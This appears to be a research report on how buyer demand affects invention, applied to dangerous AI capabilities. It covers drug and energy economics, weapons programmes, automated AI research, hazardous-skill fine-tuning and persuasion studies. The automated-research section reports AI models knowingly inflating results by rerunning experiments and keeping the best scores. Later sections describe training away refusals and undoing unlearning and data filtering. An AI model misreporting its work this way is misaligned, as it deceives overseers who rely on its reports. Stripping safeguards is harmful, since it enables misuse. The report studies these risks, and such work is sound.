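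Buyers' incentives also affect how a technology improves, which a count of inventions can miss. Before 1990, American law required most new coal-fired power plants to install equipment that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Popp found that inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but did not raise the share it removed, because plants gained nothing by exceeding 90 per cent. A 1990 law let plants trade emission permits, so they could earn money from each extra ton they removed. The number of patents fell, but new equipment removed more of the pollution. A customer who pays for an AI model to pass a fixed test may likewise get one that passes more cheaply but is no more capable beyond the test.

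Demand can also stay high after the returns to research have fallen. Solar patents peaked at 367 in 1977 and had fallen to 208 by 1981, when energy prices peaked. Popp attributes this early decline to diminishing returns. He measured returns by how likely later inventors were to cite each year's patents, adjusting for the number of later patents that could have cited them. A field whose recent patents attract few citations probably offers little to build on. This measure fell over time in most energy technologies. In fuel cells and continuous metal casting, heavy patenting in the 1960s had already used up many of the opportunities, and neither field had the surge in patents that other energy technologies had when prices rose.

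Of these economists' work, Popp's 1999 draft comes closest to comparing demand and difficulty directly. In it, a typical yearly change in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8 per cent, while a typical change in energy prices moved it by about 3.4 per cent. The two-to-one ratio is rough, because the draft's price estimates differ from the later ones. The version Popp published in 2002 still concludes that both have a strong effect. It also shows that ignoring the state of knowledge distorts the estimated effect of prices. When a simple time trend replaces the citation measure of knowledge, higher energy prices appear to reduce patenting.

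Extra government research money did much less to increase energy patenting than higher prices did. Popp estimates in his draft that the federal government had to spend over $100 million for each additional energy patent, while the average patent took about $1 million of research. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because from 1981 the government concentrated on risky, long-term research that companies were supposed to turn into products later. But it is a reason not to equate a research budget with demand, since a grant may go to a project that is decades from a working product, while a buyer rewards whoever is closest to having one.

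### The estimates side by side

| Study | Why demand changed | What the authors counted | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing in the US, 1970–2000 | Drugs with a new active ingredient | 3.5% more per 1% larger potential market | Strongest response to the market five years later |
| | | All non-generic drugs | 3.8% more | Strongest response to the current market |
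| | | All drugs, generics included | 6.2% more | Current market or five years later |
| Finkelstein | Three US vaccine policies, 1986–93 | New clinical trials | 1.2 to 1.3 more a year per disease, from about 0.5 | About one year |
| | | Approved vaccines | 0.3 to 0.4 more a year per disease | Seven years or more |
| | | Animal trials and patents | No clear change | None found within ten years |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income in 14 countries | New chemical entities on sale | 0.23% more per 1% more revenue | Not estimated (four-year periods) |
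| Newell and colleagues | Energy prices | Features of appliances on sale | New direction for some products, same overall pace | Air conditioners: mainly after 1980 |
| Popp | Energy prices, 1970–94 | Energy patents | 0.35% more per 1% higher prices | Half within 3.7 years |
| Ley and colleagues | Energy prices in 18 countries | Green innovations | 3.4% more per 10% higher prices | Prices of the previous five years, more with longer lags |

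The elasticities for medicines run from 0.23 to 6.2, but much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers measured. Acemoglu and Linn measured the potential market, which counts only people and their incomes. Between 1980 and 2000, actual drug use grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, so their elasticity of 3.5 is equivalent to about 0.9 when measured against actual use. Dubois and colleagues object that an elasticity of 4 would imply that each further drug is cheaper to develop than the last, which they find implausible for the modern industry. The conversion to actual use answers most of this objection but leaves a fourfold gap between the two studies. It is also rough, because new drugs lead people to use more drugs. Some of the growth in use was therefore an effect of invention, and the true figure may be higher than 0.9.

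Counts of trials can overstate the increase in products. About a quarter to a third of the extra vaccine trials led to an approval, compared with 40 per cent of all vaccine trials. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but additional money would probably bring in weaker candidates. Dubois and colleagues mention a study of Medicare's later extension to prescription drugs, in which a 1 per cent larger market led to 2.8 per cent more early-stage clinical trials. That is about twelve times the increase they found in drugs that reached the market. Patents are even further from use, and Popp notes that most have little commercial value. He also cites a study which found that American industries that spent 1 per cent more on controlling pollution did 0.15 per cent more research on it, with no detectable increase in patents.

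The response to demand looks even larger when imitations are counted. Acemoglu and Linn found an elasticity of 11.8 for generics alone, more than three times the figure for new ingredients. A generic's maker only has to copy a drug that already works. The nearest equivalent in AI is distillation from a stronger model. Counting all models with a hazardous skill will therefore probably show a stronger response to demand than recording only when the skill first appears. The figures for new ingredients are the better guide for forecasting that first appearance.

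### Carrying the results over to AI

These estimates support the weak form of the demand claim, that payment changes the order and timing of inventions. They are a poor test of the strong form, because most of the researchers deliberately removed difficulty from the comparison. The category effect in the ageing study controls for any lasting difference in how hard diseases are to treat, and a category with no approvals would drop out of the calculation. Finkelstein considered only diseases with at least one new vaccine trial between 1983 and 1999, and all six affected diseases already had a vaccine. Dubois and colleagues could not calculate revenue where no new drug appeared, so they left those cases out and adjusted their statistics for the omission.

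The vaccine study therefore mostly measured the effect of extra demand on projects with a fair chance of being finished. The AI counterpart of such a project is a skill that a model already shows occasionally. A developer whose model fails every attempt is more like a company that has not yet got a vaccine through animal tests. The vaccine policies had no detectable effect at that stage, although larger or longer-lasting incentives might have had one.

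The long lags seen with vaccines probably do not apply to language models. Most of a vaccine's delay comes from human trials and regulatory review, and a language model can be deployed without either. If current base models and methods can already produce a skill, the developer needs time to decide to pursue it, build training environments and run the training. This might take a few months for a skill that a program can grade. If they cannot, the developer has to wait for a better base model or a new method, and quick training runs help less.

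In the economic model that Acemoglu and Linn use, companies avoid investing long before a market exists because a rival is likely to overtake them before sales begin. Drug companies still have to start 10 to 20 years ahead because development takes that long. An AI developer that can train a skill in a few months has little reason to start before it sees a buyer. Current AI models may therefore fail tests of some skills only because developers are waiting for buyers, as demand gating would predict.

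But causes are harder to establish when developers respond quickly. Finkelstein could date a policy to a particular year and count the trials that began in the years after it. If developers respond within weeks, annual or even quarterly sales figures are too coarse to show whether spending or capability rose first. Better evidence would be a sudden change in what buyers will pay that was not caused by a change in what models can do, for example after a new law requires banks to test their networks.

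Elasticities are of little use for a skill that has almost no market yet. If spending on it grows from $100,000 to $10 million, the 9,900 per cent increase is far too large for an estimate based on the gradual ageing of a population. The vaccine figure of 6 cents per dollar avoids this problem. At that rate, if buyers offered another $20 million a year for exploit writing, developers would spend an extra $1.2 million a year on training for it. That may well be too low, since a training attempt can cost far less than a $16 million trial and the skill needs no regulator's approval. It could also be too high, because a patent protects a new vaccine from copying, while rivals may be able to distil a new skill from a model soon after its release.

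Drug research also has by-products. Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and angina, as Acemoglu and Linn note. Dubois and colleagues quote a newspaper report on Ardea Biosciences, which discovered by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might work against gout. The company had funded the original research in the hope of selling an AIDS drug, and it then pursued a gout treatment in the hope of sales of $1 billion a year. An economist who compared the number of new gout drugs with the size of the gout market would attribute the whole invention to demand from gout patients. The ability to write exploits could develop in the same way if it comes mostly from training for coding.

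## Cases where buyers paid and the technology did not come

Most estimates of how invention responds to demand leave out the things nobody managed to make. Rosenberg based his objection to Schmookler on such cases. In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), he observed that Europeans of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries wanted better navigation and better medicine. Navigation improved, but medicine improved very little because doctors could do almost nothing about infection before bacteriology existed.

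Schmookler assumed, in effect, that an invention costs about the same in every industry, so inventors go wherever the market is largest. Rosenberg replied that the sciences behind different industries mature at different times. No amount of money can buy an invention while the necessary knowledge is missing, and the cost falls as that knowledge accumulates. Demand for a cure can stay the same for centuries, so it cannot explain why the cure arrives in a particular decade.

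In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) extended the criticism to studies of individual firms that had concluded market demand was the main influence on innovation. They argued that many of these studies confused demand with need. To an economist, demand is the quantity people would buy at each price. Needs have no limit, and anyone can find one behind any product that sold. Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis, for example, traced only about a fifth of 567 innovations to a technical opportunity. But all 567 had succeeded, so the sample excluded cases where a firm saw a need, spent money on it and failed.

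In 2015, plenty of companies would have paid for a program that could turn a written request into a working application, but nobody could sell them one. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that innovation requires both a market and a technical opportunity.

Later economists answered part of the complaint by measuring demand as money, and they still found that invention rises with it. But when Alfred Kleinknecht and Bart Verspagen re-examined Schmookler's work in 1990, they found a weaker link, with causes that might run in both directions. In *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (1993), Chidamber and Kon judged the empirical studies inconclusive as a group. In 2009, Gregory Nemet described a case that fits the demand view poorly. Subsidies in California created a market for wind turbines worth billions of dollars in the early 1980s, yet the number of important wind patents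 fell as the market grew. Nemet's explanations include the industry's quick agreement on one design and inventors' doubts that the subsidies would last.

### Cancer and Alzheimer's disease

President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The annual budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder, rose from about $230 million that year to about $815 million in 1977. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the bicentenary of American independence. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared this to trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

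John Bailar and Elaine Smith reported in 1986 that the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer had risen by almost 9 per cent between 1962 and 1982. Bailar and Heather Gornik found in 1997 that the rate in 1994 was still 6 per cent higher than in 1970. The rate peaked in 1991 and fell by about a third over the next three decades. Death rates are a crude measure of technology, since much of the rise and the later fall followed changes in smoking. But the treatments that Nixon's supporters expected within five years mostly took decades, and many still do not exist.

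The money achieved most where doctors already had partial successes. Drugs had produced short remissions in children with leukaemia since the late 1940s, and doctors learned to combine them. Five-year survival for the most common childhood form rose from below 10 per cent in the early 1960s to about 90 per cent. For most common tumours in adults, researchers had no such start. In one adult leukaemia, researchers identified an abnormal chromosome in 1960, but biologists did not work out what it did until the 1980s, and imatinib, the drug that blocks its effect, reached patients only in 2001. The institute also paid for a long search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search did not produce the hoped-for vaccine, but virologists used methods developed in it to identify HIV in the early 1980s, a goal nobody was funding in 1971.

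Alzheimer's disease is a cleaner test of demand than a government research budget, since drug companies risked their own money in the hope of very large sales. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues estimated in 2022 that companies had spent $42.5 billion on clinical research into the disease since 1995. Cummings and two colleagues had earlier counted 244 drugs tested in 413 trials between 2002 and 2012. American regulators approved one of those drugs, and approved no other Alzheimer's drug with a new active ingredient until 2021. Lecanemab, which won full approval in 2023, slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale.

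One success in 244 is about 0.4 per cent, well below the 2 or 3 per cent success rate at which many AI developers consider a task worth training on. The attempts were also very slow to grade: lecanemab's main trial followed about 1,800 people for a year and a half. Many of the failed drugs had targeted the same protein, so researchers learned less from each failure than they would have from an independent attempt. Demand for a treatment funded hundreds of attempts, but it could not make them succeed and did little to shorten the wait for results.

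In 2012 the US government set a goal of effectively preventing and treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025, and over the next decade it raised annual research funding from under $500 million to more than $3 billion. It missed the goal, but drugs that modestly slow the disease did arrive in that period, so a 2012 forecast that treatment would never come would also have been wrong.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

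When a funder suddenly wants answers in a new field, most of the people who could supply them are busy with something else. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, to estimate how scientists respond when the agency offers money for a topic it has chosen. He found that it takes a lot of money to get them to change topics even slightly.

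Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, reports that a funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. The draft calls a move of that size qualitatively small. If the extra $1 million quadruples the grant, the grant rises from about $333,000 to about $1.33 million a year.

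According to the published version, more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than repay the extra cost of targeted research. But when demand rises suddenly, researchers can't change topics quickly, and much of the early money goes toward getting them to switch.

An AI developer has less need to persuade researchers to change fields when the method already exists. It can train a model on chemistry problems one day and on network security the next. But when no known method works, somebody has to leave other research to look for one, and the few people able to do that are expensive to hire.

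### Weapons programmes

A weapons programme can fail even when the buyer is rich and the science is decades old. Historians of these failures put much of the blame on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that such knowledge belongs to teams as much as to individuals, and that it decays when the team breaks up. The Soviet Union sent both documents and experienced staff to a new plant in Kazakhstan so that it could repeat work already done elsewhere, but the transfer still took years. The Soviet bioweapons programme was one of the largest in history, with tens of thousands of employees.

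The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and thousands of followers, some of them science graduates, and the police largely left it alone for several years. It tried to develop biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than its leaders intended, and injured thousands.

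Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study, describe an organisation poorly suited to research. Leaders assigned responsibility by loyalty, changed priorities abruptly and feared informers. Secrecy kept the cult from hiring experienced outsiders or asking them why something had gone wrong. The chemical work got further than the biological work partly because its leader had advanced training in the relevant field, while the head of the biological work had none in his. Danzig and colleagues tentatively suggest that chemical weapons are more accessible than biological ones to groups of this kind.

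Governments have made similar mistakes with far larger budgets. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Iraqi scientists who had strong reason to exaggerate their progress because they worked under threat for superiors who lacked technical understanding. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), explains the failure of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes in much the same way. Libya bought equipment through a smuggling network but had too few engineers to use it, and much of it was still in crates when the country gave up the programme in 2003.

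In 2012, Jacques Hymans compared dedicated nuclear weapons programmes that started before 1970 with those that started later. All seven early programmes produced a bomb, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. The later programmes should have been faster, because more of the physics was public and computers were much better. Hymans mostly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Export controls, foreign pressure and war also hindered programmes, and his comparison cannot fully separate their effects from those of bad management. Some biological programmes may have stayed small simply because few buyers wanted the weapons.

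For AI, these histories suggest that a buyer who has to hide gets less for the same money. A commercial laboratory can advertise for engineers, compare its results with published ones and dismiss a manager who lies about them. A criminal group that wants to train its own model can do little of this openly. But the comparison holds only until the model is trained. After that, anyone who copies the model file gets its full skill without the team that produced it, whereas a weapons scientist's skill leaves with him when he retires. Models that give patient technical advice may also replace some of the colleagues these programmes lacked, so the old failures don't reliably predict what a similar group could do now.

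### Automated AI research

Demand for automated AI research is strong, and the laboratories that want it most are the ones able to build it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI states that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median respondent said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff to keep their agents.

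Strong demand has not yet produced full automation of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which a model had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

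Both models overstated their findings. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a worthless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, which a careless reader will mistake for progress. The models wrote in their working notes that the repeats would inflate their scores. A laboratory that buys automated research of this quality also has to pay people to check it.

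Coming up with ideas was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been exposed to the human method during training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task. This is weak evidence about AI research in general because the test covered a single invention. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached a similar result with a different test. Its researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing time. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

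Judgement was also the weak point when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found fast gains overall. But when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

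Since March, engineering progress has looked delayed rather than blocked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish a delegated research task without human help. The figures come from the summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
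|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. Another seven months at the same pace would bring the success rates to about 71 per cent for the shorter tasks and 66 per cent for the longer ones. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the increase could come from people choosing more suitable tasks. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

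Faster progress at a whole company would be better evidence than success on single tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also concluded that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

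Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labour such a speed-up would require. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods takes researchers and also computing power for experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight:

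rate of discovery = constant × (labour)^½ × (computing power for experiments)^½

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times the labour. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired. If she is right, the company's willingness to pay for faster research was not enough until its models could do some of the work.

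Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Benchmark trends, however, can overstate what agents can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that agents complete inside companies with the lengths those trends imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark figure is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Agents can therefore be improving very quickly and still be much further from replacing researchers than the charts suggest.

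It is harder to say whether the ability to produce original research ideas is also just late. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a quick change suggests a delay rather than a barrier. Epoch AI's main test also used models older than either of these.

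A program can grade many ideas about training, but testing them can be expensive. If each attempt used 3,000 processor-hours at an assumed $2 an hour, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's published recipe would cost about $32 billion. Experiments a hundred times smaller would cost about $320 million, which a leading laboratory could afford, but they would help only if small experiments predict what works in large ones. In that case, enough money could overcome the difficulty of this part of research. However, when a research direction takes a year to prove right or wrong, a laboratory can test many directions at once but cannot get the answers any sooner.

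## Experiments that trained models for a hazardous skill

Researchers can approximate a test of how extra spending affects a dangerous AI capability. They take a finished model, pay for further training in one dangerous skill, as a buyer who wanted that skill would, and measure how much the model improves. Nobody can do the same for an Alzheimer's drug, because the search can't be rerun with twice the money.

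In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an early case that cost almost nothing. Their company, which designs drugs with AI, set its molecule-proposing model to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that the company's software rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. Nobody had paid for this skill. The company needed to predict toxicity to make its drugs safe, and the same predictions could be used to find toxic molecules. But the team made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work.

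### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI ran a far more thorough test before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model with further training. Their hypothetical attacker had technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not have built such a model from scratch. They trained it with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few real attackers could match.

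The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general benchmarks. For biology, they trained it to answer questions with a web browser, using a mix of public, internal and purpose-made data.

Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browser access, so a buyer of this training would mostly have been paying for elicitation. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

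The training helped much less with skills the model lacked. gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it still fell short of them after the team built a dataset to improve this skill. It scored one point higher than o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are private, on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but lower on all the other internal tests. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

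Other open-weight models were already close to the retrained gpt-oss. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 matched it on tacit knowledge, and R1 was only slightly behind on published protocols. The retrained model was clearly ahead on a new troubleshooting test, but gpt-oss was already clearly ahead before the training. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models this training, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look better than it would against models that had been trained in a similar way.

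For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, and software can check whether the text is right. The model practised on 264 challenges, mostly from high school and college competitions, and the team kept the professional ones for the final test. Its score on those rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. The team also built five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, where an attacker must carry out a series of steps. Without hints, o3 and both versions of gpt-oss failed on all five.

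This result is awkward for demand gating, which predicts a sharp jump when a well-funded developer trains for a skill that a program can grade. Wallace and colleagues attribute it to what the model had already learned. The model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and more practice on hacking puzzles did little to fix the remaining failures.

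Other ways to raise the score also did little. The team tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting the model choose between several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what simple persistence would achieve, using the formula

share of challenges solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The exponent α would be 1 if each attempt were independent, and it is lower if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The fitted curve suggests that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker who searches public code for flaws on his own computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system would risk being noticed long before reaching that number.

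A defender of demand gating can reply that OpenAI used too little training material. DeepSeek's published recipe goes through about 333,000 questions. With only 264 challenges, a model would have to attempt each one about 1,260 times to get as much practice. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred puzzles could not make that model a capable hacker, but it doesn't show whether tens of thousands of realistic environments would have, or whether the same training would work on the much stronger models of late 2026.

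OpenAI did not train gpt-oss for the third danger it tracks, AI that improves AI. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that some further training was unlikely to change this much. It had already practised on many software engineering and research tasks, so they expected further training to bring out little extra ability. If this untested judgement is right, demand for coding assistants had already produced most of the ability that demand for automated research could have added to that model.

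### What extra persuasion costs

Persuasion has no automatic grader, so researchers have to pay human participants to measure it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

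The researchers tried two kinds of targeted training. In the first, they trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. In the second, they trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would persuade the listener. They then used this reward model to select the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.32 points for the open-weight models but only about 0.63 for the leading commercial ones, and in one of the two experiments it had no effect on the commercial models.

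They also compared models of different sizes and found that ten times as much computing in pretraining went with a gain of 1.59 points. This makes it possible to express any other gain as an equivalent increase in computing:

equivalent increase = 10^(gain / 1.59)

The last column of the table is this report's own calculation.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in pretraining computing |
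|---|---|---|
| Information about the listener | 0.43 | 1.9-fold |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 2.5-fold |
| Ten times the pretraining computing | 1.59 | 10-fold |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28-fold |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 | 29-fold |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 160-fold |

These equivalents are rough. Given the uncertainty in the 1.59-point estimate alone, the 29-fold figure could be anywhere from 12-fold to almost 150-fold. If we include only the models that the researchers gave identical conversational training, ten times the computing corresponds to 1.83 points, and the 29-fold figure falls to 19-fold. The 2.5-fold figure for the commercial models is even less certain, because size had no reliable effect among them.

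The reward model also makes every reply more expensive, because the persuading model has to write 12 or 20 replies for each one the listener reads, and the reward model has to score them all. A developer pays for extra pretraining once, but for this extra computing in every conversation. With the reward model, a small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9 and was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so this doesn't show that a small model could do the same alone.

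The training was cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the 56,283 used for the reward model took about 8,400 hours of people's time. At an assumed £12 an hour, that costs about £100,000, which a political party or a government could afford. But it would make little sense for them to start with training, because telling a model to argue with facts and evidence had almost the same effect and cost nothing.

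The largest gain in the table came from an ordinary product update. Both versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, and OpenAI had changed only the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI kept that training private, so outsiders can't tell whether it aimed at persuasion. More likely, OpenAI wanted a more informative and agreeable assistant, and persuasiveness was a by-product. When told to use facts, the newer version made far more checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion throughout the experiments. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

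*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the by-product explanation. Ordinary commercial models, given a good prompt but no further training, moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching with the model that had beaten them raised their average by one point, which was not statistically significant.

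The models beat the coached debaters by writing a lot very quickly. When the researchers held them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. Every chat model can write quickly and at length, and no buyer of propaganda had to pay for that ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional canvassers when asked to raise donations for Save the Children. It added 21.3 pence to what people gave out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), seven commercial models outperformed standard campaign advertisements overall, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

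These conversations took place because researchers paid people to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to normal use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Support for a specific proposal moved by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about the subject moved it by 21 points.

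The covert method persuaded people less partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered it. Lack of exposure cannot explain the whole difference, though. On the researchers' full scale of opinion, the covert method moved the group by 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the 60 per cent who saw a mention, they moved by about 0.057, which is still less than a sixth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. A few passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a sustained argument.

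Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models' effect on opinions faded over time, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they questioned their participants again five to ten months later. Someone who wants to change a country's politics with a chatbot therefore needs a more persuasive model less than a way to get millions of people to argue with it repeatedly.

### Models that never saw the hazardous data

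Every chat model can already argue. To start with models that lack the relevant knowledge, several teams have removed it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on hazardous biology, about 8 per cent of the total under the stricter filter. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on a biology test whose answers were hard to guess from the wording of the options.

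O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of material they had missed. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Hazardous knowledge is much easier to restore in models that learned it before developers tried to train it out, evidently because those models, unlike the filtered ones, still have it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that fewer than 100 examples can undo such "unlearning".

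The computing is cheap in either case. The table uses prices of $4 to $5 for an hour on one high-end processor. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assumed these prices in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, where they ran the same sort of test on protein models. The two middle entries are for Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences the way a language model predicts text. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to restore what was left out.

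| Study | Model | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | About $50 | Substantial resistance |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About $3 | Predicts an unseen virus species as well as harmless DNA, after training on its close relatives |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About $116 | Correlation with measured effects of mutations rises from 0.03 to 0.16 |
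| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 650 million parameters | About $15 | Full recovery at predicting viral proteins |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 | Full recovery at predicting viral proteins |

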